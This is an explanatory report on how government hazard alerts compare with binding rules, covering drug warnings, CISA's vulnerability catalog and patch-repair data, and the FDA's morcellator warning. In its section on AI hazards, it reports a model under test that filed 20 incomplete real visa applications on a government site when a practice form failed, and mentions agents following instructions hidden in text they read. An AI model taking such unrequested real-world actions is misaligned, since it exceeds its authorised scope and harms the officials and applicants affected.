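# Government advisories and alerts as a response to AI hazards

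## What a government hazard alert is and how it differs from a binding rule

A hazard alert, or advisory, is a public warning from a government body that describes a danger and recommends what to do about it. Ignoring one is not in itself an offence. A binding rule, such as a law, order or directive, carries legal consequences for those it covers if they disobey it. Governments use both against contaminated food, faulty machines, flawed software and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They often issue an alert first because it is quicker to produce.

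Spain used both an alert and binding controls to address the same hazard. In February 2018 its medicines agency warned that use of fast-acting fentanyl, a strong opioid meant for sudden bursts of cancer pain, had more than doubled between 2010 and 2016, and reminded doctors to keep to the approved use. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* (Pozuelo, Abdala-Kuri et al., 2026) tracked deliveries to pharmacies in the province of Santa Cruz de Tenerife and found that consumption stayed flat for more than a year after the warning. It began to fall in April 2019, when the regional government tightened its electronic prescribing system, and fell again after July 2021, when the health ministry required a check before pharmacies could dispense the drug. By 2022 annual consumption was 55% below the 2018 level.

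### From public statement to ban

Governments have several instruments between a remark at a press conference and a ban. The list below describes them as they work in the United States, roughly in order of force. The times given are typical, and an emergency shortens most of them.

| Instrument | Who may issue it | Usual time | What happens to someone who ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public statement | Any official or agency | Hours to days | Nothing in law |
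| Hazard alert | An agency whose job includes warning the public | Hours to weeks | No penalty, but a weaker position if harm follows |
| Voluntary guidance | Standards bodies and expert agencies | Weeks to years | No penalty, though courts and customers may use it as a yardstick of reasonable care |
| Warning letter | A regulator or attorney general who suspects a named firm of breaking existing law | Weeks to months | No penalty for ignoring the letter itself, but a lawsuit or fine may follow under the law it cites |
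| Negotiated recall | The maker, by agreement with a regulator | Days for poisoned food, months for car defects | The regulator may go public, go to court or, where it has the power, order the recall |
| Mandatory order | A court, or a regulator with power under a statute | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Fines, seizure or contempt of court |
| Ban | A legislature, or a regulator through formal rulemaking | Often years | Selling or using the product becomes unlawful |

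The distinctions in the middle of the table are less clear in practice. Gellhorn (1973), in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies*, described how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a large food recall programme when it had no power to order a recall. (Congress did not give it a general power to order food recalls until 2011.) It could seek seizures and injunctions, but both were expensive and slow and needed a court's approval. So the agency asked firms to recall products "voluntarily" and backed the request with threats of seizure, injunction and a public announcement. Gellhorn judged that the threat of an announcement was usually the most persuasive. By fiscal 1970 the FDA was obtaining about 1,400 recalls a year, and its seizures and injunctions had declined in proportion.

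The same document can also bind some readers and only advise others. The KEV catalog, a list of software flaws that attackers are known to have used, is kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is binding on federal civilian agencies and only advice for everyone else. Officials sometimes speak as if a rule existed when the accompanying guidance is voluntary. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new AI task force declared in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. About a week later, three federal agencies published ten incident practices for the same companies, including "Notify Government," and called them all voluntary, which left it somewhat unclear what the companies were obliged to do.

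### Why people act on a warning they could ignore

An alert without legal force can change behaviour in four ways, the simplest of which is giving people new information and a fix. In December 2021, a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a record-keeping component used in a vast range of software. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, told companies how to check whether they used it and where to download the corrected version. Conditions were about as favourable as they get, because a fix existed and companies could apply it without waiting for anyone else. Where there is no fix, an agency can only ask people to stop using the product, which is easy with a tin of soup but much harder with a system that a business depends on.

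Alerts also make it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about a hazard. In March 2017 the US government's cybersecurity experts alerted Equifax, a credit-reporting company, and others to a critical flaw in widely used web software, for which a free patch was available. Equifax did not patch it everywhere, and the personal information of 147 million people leaked. The alert was not binding, but US law, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reads it, requires companies to take reasonable steps against flaws they know about, and Equifax had been alerted to this one. The FTC announced that Equifax would pay at least $575 million in a settlement with federal and state authorities, and later gave the figure as $700 million.

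A third route is for an institution, such as a hospital, insurer or large purchaser, to turn the advice into a rule of its own. In April 2017 the Spanish medicines agency warned against giving flutamide to women, who were taking it for acne and hair loss. Flutamide is a prostate cancer drug that can damage the liver. A month later the public health service in Galicia suspended every active electronic prescription of the drug for women, but doctors could reactivate them. Vázquez-Mourelle, Carracedo-Martínez and Figueiras (2020), in *Impact of a health alert and its implementation on flutamide prescriptions*, found that women's use immediately fell by between a third and a half (the paper gives both figures). The numbers behind this drop are small, and the researchers estimate that doctors received 30 notices and overrode 13 of them.

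Finally, a warning can signal that enforcement may follow. In its Log4j advice, the FTC cited the Equifax settlement and said it would use "its full legal authority" against companies that failed to take reasonable steps. This works only if the agency has some enforcement authority, so an alert from a body with no such powers has to rely on the other three routes.

### The argument over regulating by warning

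Few people object to warnings of serious and immediate danger. People disagree about how sure an agency should be before it names a product, and whether it may use publicity as a penalty.

The main arguments for publicity are that it is fast and costs little. When botulism is a possibility, people may die while an agency waits for a hearing, and the FDA's commissioner argued in 1971 that the agency must sometimes act before the science is complete. There is also good evidence that publicity changes how firms behave. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied press releases that the US workplace safety regulator began issuing in 2009 about sites that had broken its rules. The regulator used a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise, so Johnson could compare what happened after cases on either side of it. A single release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 additional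 inspections would have. Because these releases publicised breaches of binding rules, the result is stronger evidence for using publicity alongside law than for using it instead of law.

One argument against alerts is that they can harm producers whose products are safe. On 9 November 1959 the US health secretary, Arthur Flemming, urged the public not to buy cranberries from Washington and Oregon, because a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats might have contaminated them. He would not vouch for berries from other states either, and told a reporter he would not be eating any that Thanksgiving. Almost the entire national crop went unsold. Testing later cleared 99% of it, and the government paid growers about $8.5 million. Gellhorn objected that the growers had no hearing before the warning and that no court could have repaired the damage. In 1971 the FDA warned of botulism in a brand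 of green beans, then withdrew the warning three days later when it emerged that a patient's antibiotics had caused the positive test. Mistaken warnings have continued since Gellhorn's article. The trade magazine Food Safety describes a suit by Florida tomato growers over a mistaken FDA warning about Salmonella, in which an appeals court ruling left producers with little recourse.

Two soup cases from 1971 are more instructive because the agency was right about the danger both times. After a man died from eating Bon Vivant vichyssoise, the FDA recalled 6,444 cans and then everything the company made. Bon Vivant filed for bankruptcy within a month. Only five cans turned out to contain the toxin. Weeks later, Campbell found the same toxin in a test can, recalled 4,799 cans itself and suffered little damage to its reputation. Some suspected the FDA of making an example of a small firm, but Gellhorn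 accepted its explanation that Campbell's records showed which cans were suspect, while Bon Vivant's were so poor that the agency had to treat all its cans as suspect. The better a maker can trace what it has sold, the more narrowly an agency can target an alert.

Gellhorn also worried that an agency that punishes by press release is using a sanction the legislature never gave it, and that it may stop testing or asking for proper powers. Another worry was that too much publicity can lead people to ignore warnings. The US road safety regulator gave about the same publicity to every car defect, serious or trivial, and Gellhorn suspected that "notice saturation" helped explain why drivers paid so little attention.

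Gellhorn proposed that an agency issue damaging publicity only if it has authority to do so, the publicity serves a legitimate purpose such as warning, no less harmful alternative would work, the information is likely to be accurate and correctly understood, and the benefit is worth the risk of harm. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, took up much of this in *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973). ACUS added that an agency should correct an error in the same way it publicized the error.

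Cortez (2011), in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era*, found that most agencies still had no standards for adverse publicity, though the FDA and FTC had adopted some. Courts mostly declined to review such statements because they did not regard them as final agency action, the kind of decision that a party can normally challenge. Tight budgets had made publicity more tempting, social media had made it easier to issue and to misread, and share prices had begun to react even to news of a preliminary investigation. Cortez proposes that courts review publicity for abuse of discretion and that Congress, in exchange, strengthen agencies' formal powers where they need it. Formal powers matter for AI because a regulator with no other tools is the most tempted to rely on warnings, although courts limit how much officials may pressure private firms.

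### Measuring what an alert does

Five measures make it possible to compare alerts about quite different dangers:

- Time to alert: the days from when the maker or a public body knew of the hazard to publication of the alert.
- Response time: the days from publication to the first measurable change by those who can remove the danger.
- Uptake: the share of those addressed who have done what the alert recommends by a stated date.
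- Persistence: how much of the change remains once attention has moved on or a supporting measure has ended.
- Side effects: changes that nobody intended, such as a switch to a product that is no safer.

Persistence and side effects get the least attention, but either can reverse a judgment about whether an intervention worked. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* found that extra hurdles to prescribing in the Valencia region steadily reduced prescriptions, but only while the hurdles were in place. The Bon Vivant recall had the side effect of cutting one competitor's vichyssoise sales by 25–30%. Goedecke et al. (2018) reviewed 153 articles on the effects of medicines regulation and found that researchers rarely looked for unintended consequences.

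A change that follows an alert may have other causes. The usual method in medicine, interrupted time series analysis, fits a trend to data from the months before the alert, extends it forward and compares it with what happened. The result is reliable only if nothing else changed. In July 2011 Australia and the United Kingdom issued advisories linking the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer, and use of the drug fell. But *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories* lists several other possible explanations. Australian use was already declining, newer drugs were becoming more popular, and both an American warning and a published study had appeared in the preceding ten months.

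It is also hard to separate the effects of measures introduced close together. Flutamide's warning and prescription block came only a month apart, too close to distinguish their effects statistically. Vázquez-Mourelle and colleagues argue that the block caused most of the change. Their stronger evidence is that private medicine, which had the warning but no block, showed no significant change. They also cite the lack of change in men's use, but this is weak support because the warning was not about men. In Valencia, the trend in fentanyl prescriptions turned upward after the national warning. The researchers attributed this to the warning having no effect and to a rebound after hurdles to prescribing had just ended.

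An alert's effect is easier to estimate with a comparison group and data pooled from many alerts. *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (2022) used both, drawing on prescription records from several countries. The advisories reduced prescribing by 6% on average, according to AusDoc's *Why doctors may pay scant attention to medicine safety warnings*, and the researchers blamed vague wording. Six per cent is a sensible starting expectation for a warning alone to professionals, though an alert that comes with a free software patch might do much better.

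### Deployed models and dangerous behaviour

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to respond, whereas conventional software follows instructions a programmer wrote. The developer trains the model and can change it. A deployer puts it to use in a product or an organisation, which makes it a deployed model. A model connected to tools that let it run code or send messages by itself is an AI agent. If the developer publishes the model's files for anyone to download and run, it is an open-weight model, and the developer can no longer change or withdraw the downloaded copies.

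Dangerous model behaviour means something a deployed model does or produces, because of how its developer or deployer built it and set it up, that causes or could cause serious harm. The nearest official term is narrower. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance from October 2026, defines an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's limits or controls. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.) Hoefer describes a clear example. A model that Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, without being told to, filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The model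 was still being tested, not deployed, but the official definition covers development and evaluation as well as use.

A control incident is different from a software flaw. NIST, NSA and CISA say that a system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source in a control incident. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into someone else's computers, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment has caused a control incident without necessarily hacking anything. Criminal misuse is also different, because a person supplies the intent. The agencies count an action as instructed even when the agent was following instructions that an attacker hid in text it read, and they do not treat such an action as the primary cause of a control incident.

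Some of the hardest cases fall outside the official term. A chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager to self-harm has not escaped anyone's control, and an image generator that turns a stranger's photograph into a nude is doing what its user asked. Both count as dangerous model behaviour because the developer could have built the model to respond differently.

Whom an alert should address depends on the kind of hazard. Each organisation that runs flawed software can install a patch, and the police or the service provider can act against someone who misuses a model. If the hazard is the model's own behaviour, it is mostly the developer who can correct it, by retraining or restricting the model, while deployers can limit what the model has access to. With an open-weight model, only the people running the copies can act, and there may be no list of them.

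## Software flaws: one US list that binds federal agencies and advises everyone else

Most alerts are issued either as advice or as an order, so it is hard to know what the same warning would have achieved in the other form. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog comes closest to a natural comparison, because federal civilian agencies must act on its entries while everyone else may ignore them. Both groups face the same danger and have the same fix, and the main difference between them is the obligation to act.

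### How CISA lists a flaw

Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalog, a flaw must meet three conditions before CISA lists it.

To be listed, a flaw needs an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which gives each publicly known flaw its own number, such as CVE-2023-38831 for a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR. Approved organisations assign the numbers and can reserve one before publishing any details, so a software maker sometimes releases a patch while the public entry is still blank. A company's scanning software can use the number to check every machine the company owns for the exact flaw CISA listed.

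There must also be reliable evidence that attackers have used the flaw or tried to. A researcher's demonstration doesn't count. CISA gets its evidence from security firms, researchers, other governments and its own work on break-ins. When the evidence is a news story or a company's press release, CISA checks the original source and leaves the flaw off the list if it has doubts.

Finally, the flaw must have a clear remedy, usually an update from the software's maker. This makes the catalog, like the Log4j warning, a favourable case for testing whether alerts work.

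The catalog can include flaws of any severity. The usual severity score, which runs from low to critical, does not reflect whether anyone is using the flaw, and attackers often combine several lesser flaws to get in. When CISA wrote the directive's guidance, the national database held more than 160,000 flaws, and attackers had used fewer than 4% of them. The catalog shows people which few warnings to act on first, so it is partly an answer to what Gellhorn called notice saturation.

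CISA says it updates the catalog within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw. That is fast, but by then someone has usually already been attacked. By CISA's count, attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day the flaws became public and 75% within 28 days.

### The order behind the list

Federal law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue "binding operational directives" to federal agencies and requires the agencies to comply. The directives also cover systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf. National security systems and some military and intelligence systems are exempt.

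BOD 22-01 gave agencies two weeks to fix most listed flaws and six months for those with identifiers from before 2021, though CISA could change these defaults where the risk was grave. Three weeks became the usual deadline from early 2022. CISA grants no waivers, so an agency that can't fix a machine in time must take it off the network or isolate it.

The order's enforcement provisions were weak, however. Agencies had to report their progress, and CISA had to send an annual status report to officials including the head of the White House budget office. But SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines. The comparison is therefore between advice and a legal duty backed by reporting rather than fines.

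### What Bitsight saw from outside

The most useful data on both groups comes from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning the internet. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) examined 1.4 million organisations worldwide in 2023. Bitsight could detect 7,772 flaws, including 195 in the catalog, or about a fifth of those listed at the time. Its scans covered only internet-facing machines and flaws it could confirm without breaking in.

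Edwards recorded when Bitsight first and last saw each flaw at each organisation, then estimated how long repairs took using survival analysis, which doctors also use to follow patients after a diagnosis. This method includes flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which an average of completed repairs would leave out.

The median time to repair was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones. Organisations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast if they were listed, and high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast. Listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

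About 40% of detected cases of listed flaws were gone by CISA's deadline. This is not the share of organisations that met the deadlines, and it combines deadlines that ranged from one week to six months. The share varied widely between flaws. Organisations fixed BlueKeep, a well-known Windows flaw, on time in more than 60% of cases. For one critical flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, found at about 6% of organisations, the figure was around 9%.

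On average, federal agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, an absolute difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%.

### How much of this is the list's doing?

The gap between 174 and 621 days is weak evidence that listing a flaw speeds up its repair. CISA lists flaws because attackers are using them, and people who follow security news may also hear about the attacks from the software's maker or the press. Listed flaws are also more serious on average. In Bitsight's sample, nearly 60% of them were critical, compared with 30% of unlisted flaws, so part of the gap would exist even without the catalog.

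The result for medium-severity flaws is a reason not to credit the list with too much. If a listing had a large effect by itself, I would expect organisations to have fixed listed medium-severity flaws faster too. The sample of 195 can't have included many of these, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result alone, but the ransomware figures suggest the same thing.

Organisations fixed flaws in CISA's catalog about 2.5 times as fast if ransomware gangs used them. The catalog labels these flaws, but CISA only made the labels public in October 2023, near the end of the period Edwards studied. For most of that year, organisations must have been reacting to something else, most likely the attacks themselves.

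Organisations outside the federal government generally fixed flaws with shorter deadlines sooner, even though the deadlines did not bind them. The deadlines may not be the reason, because CISA gives the shortest ones to the most urgent flaws. Flaws with a one-week deadline were nearly twice as likely to be used in ransomware attacks. Organisations fixed flaws with a six-month deadline faster than this pattern would suggest. Those flaws were mostly old, typically public for about two and a half years before CISA listed them, and any routine update would have removed them.

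A better test would be an interrupted time series, like those in the drug studies, to check whether a flaw's rate of repair changes on the date CISA lists it. This would work badly for new flaws, because news of the attacks and the listing often arrive within a day of each other, but better for old flaws that CISA listed long after the attacks became public. Another option is to compare listed flaws with unlisted ones that attackers also use and makers have also fixed. Edwards suspects that such flaws exist because CISA passes over software that federal agencies are unlikely to run. His study instead compares listed flaws with all the others.

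The federal comparison is more persuasive because both groups faced the same listed flaws, with the same publicity and the same patches. However, it measures only what the obligation adds to the advice, not the effect of the advice itself. The groups also differ in other ways. Federal agencies tend to be large, and larger organisations fixed listed flaws faster throughout Bitsight's data. Agencies also get help from a government dashboard that flags listed flaws on their own machines. Conversely, some companies in the comparison group may treat CISA's deadlines as their own policy, which would make the obligation's effect look smaller than it is. Fifteen percentage points is a reasonable first estimate of what the whole federal package of orders and help adds, but the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

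### Why a median is a poor guide

The median repair time can be 174 days even though a third of organisations' critical flaws disappear within a week, because repair need not proceed at a steady pace.

Suppose organisations fixed the same fraction of the remaining flaws each day. With a median time to fix of 174 days, the share still open after *t* days would be 2 to the power of −*t*/174. Organisations would have fixed about 3% of the flaws after one week, 8% after 21 days and just over half after six months.

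Bitsight's 40% is not directly comparable with the 8% because it includes flaws with six-month deadlines. The one-week figure for critical flaws is a cleaner check. Organisations outside the federal government fixed 34% of these flaws on time, more than ten times the 3% that a steady rate predicts. Critical flaws have a shorter median fix time than listed flaws as a whole, but at a steady rate, even a 30-day median would mean only 15% were fixed in the first week.

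The steady-rate model leaves out differences between organisations. Suppose half of all vulnerable machines belong to organisations that halve their backlog every week, and the other half to organisations that take a year to halve theirs. The median time to fix a flaw across the whole group is about 30 days, which describes neither half. Organisations fix 26% of the flaws in the first week, but after two months nearly all the flaws still open belong to the slow half.

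Real data has this shape. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) draws on about a billion repair records from more than 10,000 organisations that use the company's scanning software. Each record covers one listed flaw on one machine, with time measured from when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog. The table gives the share still open in two reporting years, each running from November to October. The last column, calculated from the 2025 figures, gives the time it would take to halve the backlog at that interval's pace.

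| Days since listing | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 | Halving time since the previous row, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% | – |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 22 days |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 82 days |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% | 147 days |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 317 days |

In 2025, half of the 527 million records in the backlog had been closed by around day 17. If the number still open had kept halving at that pace, only a few hundred would have remained after a year, but about 47 million did. The share still open fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364, so repair had nearly stopped.

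Qualys attributes the tail of unpatched machines to old systems, unclear ownership and machines that are too important to switch off for an update. The tail also includes remote laptops and forgotten servers. Another reminder from CISA is unlikely to help much when an organization doesn't know it owns a server. Edwards notes that owners may have protected some of these machines in other ways, so they may be less dangerous than they look.

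Qualys's customers fixed flaws much faster than the organisations Bitsight watched. For critical flaws in 2025, only a third were still open 21 days after CISA listed them. This does not show that repair improved dramatically after 2023, because Qualys's customers pay for software that finds flaws, and its scanners cover machines inside the network as well as those facing the internet. Customers had also fixed about 15% of the critical flaws before CISA listed them, so the list cannot have prompted those repairs.

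### Repair slowed in 2025

Both large datasets published in 2026 show a setback in repairing listed flaws. In Qualys's data, repair became faster in 2023 and again in 2024, then slowed in 2025 to roughly its 2023 speed. The share of listed flaws still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35% in 2025.

The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual report on data breaches, and its 2026 edition drew partly on Qualys's data. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the 13,000 organisations Verizon studied had fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. These delays matter because 31% of breaches began with software flaws, which overtook stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*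 (2026).

Qualys reports that its customers closed 91% of their records in the same year, far above Verizon's 26%, probably because Verizon counts only flaws that were fully fixed. A company that patches 990 of its 1,000 vulnerable machines has closed 99% of its records but has not fully fixed the flaw. Qualys's figure better measures how much work people did after a warning. Verizon's may be closer to what an attacker cares about, because one unpatched machine can be enough for an attack.

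The main reason for the setback seems to be the volume of flaws to patch. Qualys counted 78% more records of listed flaws in 2025 than in 2024, and the median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 listed flaws to patch instead of 11, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Qualys says the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, and concludes that teams worked as fast as before but had too much to do. That median covers only the flaws that teams closed, so it would miss any slowdown among the ones they never got to. Still, volume grew enough to make the explanation plausible.

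AI is a less likely cause of the 2025 figures. Help Net Security notes that the data predates the surge in attackers using AI to find flaws.

Qualys argues that no amount of extra staff will close the gap and that organisations need to automate repair. Abbasi (2026) makes the same case for the company in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, and reports Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light", or a maximum speed, for any process that relies on human approval. Qualys sells automation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but one of its figures supports the idea of a limit. In each of the four years, between 58% and 63% of listed flaws were still open a week after a scanner first found them, despite better tools and more pressure from regulators.

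This evidence shows that an alert's uptake can fall because readers have too many other alerts to deal with, even when they take each one seriously. Whether the catalog has lost influence is unclear, because Qualys has no comparison group of unlisted flaws, and repair of those may have slowed just as much or more.

### The three-day rule of June 2026

CISA responded by making its order more selective and setting much shorter deadlines for the worst flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a new directive issued on 10 June, bases each deadline on whether the machine is exposed to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attacker would gain total or only partial control of the machine. CISA said it made the change partly because the time between a patch and an attack is shrinking, and that attackers'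 use of AI may shrink it further.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a software security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the full set of deadlines. The table below arranges its 16 combinations to show the effect of a listing.

| What else is true of the flaw and the machine | Deadline if listed | Deadline if not listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
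| None of the other three | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Total control only | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Automatable only | 14 days | 60 days |
| Exposed only | 14 days | 60 days |
| Automatable and total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
| Exposed and automatable | 3 days | 14 days |
| Exposed and total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| All three | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |

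The three-day limit applies when the answer to at least three of the four questions is yes, so it can cover a flaw that is not on the list. Some summaries give the impression that all four answers must be yes. The check for intruders is needed because a patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside.

The security company runZero counted 31 listed flaws that already had three-day deadlines when the directive came out. The directive introduced a published rule for when the short deadline applies and allowed agencies to leave many minor flaws until the next upgrade.

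Agencies had until 7 August 2026 to update their policies and must begin meeting the deadlines by 7 December 2026, so their compliance has not yet been measured. The earlier record suggests that they will find the deadlines difficult to meet, since federal agencies missed the one-week deadline for nearly half of critical flaws in Bitsight's data. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

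Agencies may also lack the information they need. CISA says it publishes answers to three of the four questions for every CVE number, and agencies must work out for themselves whether their own machines are exposed. But the security company VulnCheck found that only 45.8% of CVE entries had the necessary ratings, so agencies would have to assess the rest by hand.

### From federal agencies to their suppliers

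CISA still has no power to impose these deadlines on private companies. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, "strongly encourages" others to adopt similar measures. But the government is also a very large customer, and it can write such deadlines into its contracts. Wiley Rein notes that CISA has told agencies to review their contracts so that suppliers who run federal systems can meet the directive's requirements.

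Cloud companies face the strictest version of this, because they need certification from FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, to host federal data. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its new rules on fixing flaws mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP announced that the rules would become mandatory on 7 December 2026 instead. Companies that are not ready by then can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, which every agency will hear about. After that, FedRAMP will revoke their certification.

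A supplier can therefore lose its federal business over the same kind of failure for which BOD 22-01 did not penalise an agency. FedRAMP lets a company depart from CISA's deadlines for listed flaws if it has a valid technical reason, and for other flaws it may be enough to block the route an attacker would use. But FedRAMP is stricter than CISA in requiring companies to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise. Under CISA's table, that assumption puts every listed flaw on an exposed machine under the three-day limit.

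Galicia's health service turned a drug warning into a block on prescriptions in the same way, except that here a purchaser takes the place of the hospital system. The effect could extend further than CISA intends. Wiley Rein warns that people may misread the deadlines as a patching schedule for every organisation, including those with no federal contracts. The firm also points out that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch, which faster deadlines can't fix.

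## Medical devices: the FDA's 2014 warning on power morcellators

In April 2014, the FDA warned that power morcellators, which were popular surgical tools, could spread undetected cancer. Unlike the software flaws in CISA's catalog, this hazard had no ready fix, so the agency asked surgeons to operate in other ways. It did not order them to stop using the tools, but within a year they had cut their use in keyhole hysterectomies by about 80%, an unusually large response to a warning.

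### A cancer that looks like a fibroid

A power morcellator is a motorised blade that spins inside a tube. In keyhole surgery, it cuts tissue into pieces small enough to come out through an opening of about two centimetres. Gynaecologists used it to treat fibroids, which are noncancerous growths in the uterus, by removing the fibroids alone (a myomectomy) or the whole uterus (a hysterectomy). In trials cited by the FDA (2017), women who had a keyhole hysterectomy returned to normal activities about two weeks sooner than women who had open abdominal surgery, and had fewer wound infections.

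A uterine sarcoma, an aggressive cancer, can look like a fibroid, and no test can reliably distinguish the two before surgery. If a surgeon cuts up a sarcoma with a morcellator, fragments may spread through the abdomen and pelvis. The device is working as designed when this happens, so doctors probably would not have reported such a case before November 2014, according to health care providers cited in *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

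When the FDA cleared the first morcellator in 1991, it knew the device could spread tissue. It thought the danger was small because published estimates of hidden sarcoma ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 women with presumed fibroids. A 2012 study of 1,091 morcellations at one hospital found a rate nine times the 1 in 10,000 that doctors were quoting to patients. The FDA first heard of a case in November 2013 and issued its warning five months later, nearly a year and a half after the 2012 study.

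The FDA based the warning on its estimate, from nine studies, that about 1 in 350 women having surgery for fibroids had a hidden sarcoma. About 1 in 500 had leiomyosarcoma, a type that starts in the muscle of the uterus, as fibroids do. One professional society objected that the FDA's search terms might have missed relevant studies, and said a figure between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 2,000 was more appropriate.

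In 2017 the FDA used newer studies to update its estimate of how many women having surgery for fibroids have an undetected uterine sarcoma. Assuming the true rate is the same across studies, the estimate is about 1 in 305. Allowing the rate to vary between groups of patients gives an average of about 1 in 360, with a plausible range from 1 in 225 to 1 in 580. Both results support the 2014 estimate, although a single American study supplied nearly two thirds of the patients. The rate varies much more with age than with the choice of statistical method, and it approached 2–3% among women over 60.

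It is less certain how much morcellation worsens the outlook for a woman who has one of these cancers. In one study that the FDA reviewed, an estimated 19% of women with leiomyosarcoma were alive and free of disease three years after power morcellation, compared with 54% of those who had no morcellation. But the confidence interval around the 19% ran from 1% to 54%. Several other comparisons also found worse outcomes after morcellation, but they were small too.

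### Two notices and no order

On 17 April 2014 the FDA published a safety communication, its usual form of hazard alert for medical devices, discouraging the use of power morcellators to treat fibroids. It also wrote to manufacturers, urging them to review their labels. Two Boston hospitals, Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General, soon banned power morcellation in all hysterectomies and myomectomies, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA, hospitals caution against laparoscopic power morcellation during hysterectomy and myomectomy*. On 30 July the main manufacturer, Ethicon, began withdrawing its morcellators worldwide.

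On 24 November the FDA replaced the April notice with *UPDATED Laparoscopic Uterine Power Morcellation in Hysterectomy and Myomectomy* (2014), addressed to hospitals, professional associations and manufacturers as well as doctors and patients. The FDA now warned against using the device for these operations in "the vast majority of women" and asked manufacturers to add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about the spread of cancer. The new labels were to rule out the device for tissue that might be cancerous, for fibroid patients around or past menopause, and for those whose tissue a surgeon could remove whole. The guidance was not legally binding, but by November 2016 all seven manufacturers still selling a relevant device had followed it.

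The FDA had stronger powers that it did not use against power morcellators. Federal law lets it order a manufacturer to stop distributing a device, and then to recall it, if the device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. It can also ban a device that poses an unreasonable and substantial risk that new labelling cannot correct. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2015) describes how Amy Reed, a patient with an aggressive cancer, and her husband, the heart surgeon Hooman Noorchashm, campaigned for a ban.

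A ban would have removed the device for everyone, and the FDA thought some women still needed it. The journalist Linda Johnson (2014) reported in *FDA strengthens warning on device linked to cancer* that the FDA's William Maisel thought the device might suit a small number of women who needed fibroids removed but wanted to protect the uterus. Surgeons also use morcellators on kidneys and spleens. Federal law largely lets doctors decide how to use a device that is legally on sale, so a warning was the simplest way to discourage one use without restricting the others.

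One part of the November notice did rest on a binding rule. The FDA said it considered the spread of a hidden cancer a serious injury, which hospitals and manufacturers must report by law. In December 2015 it began inspecting hospitals with known cases, and it found significant lapses in reporting at all five hospitals it had chosen because of morcellators. By September 2016 the FDA had identified 285 reports of cancers spread by the device, fewer than 2% of which were mandatory reports from hospitals and similar facilities.

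### How far use fell

Jason Wright of Columbia University and colleagues measured how morcellator use changed after the warning, using a database covering more than 500 hospitals and about 15% of hospital patients in the United States. Medical Xpress' *Use of electric power morcellation for hysterectomy declines following FDA warning* (2016) summarises their JAMA study. Of the 203,520 women in the database who had a hysterectomy between January 2013 and March 2015, 117,653 had minimally invasive surgery. Surgeons used a power morcellator in 13.5% of the minimally invasive operations in early 2013, 13.7% at the end of that year and 2.8% in the first quarter of 2015.

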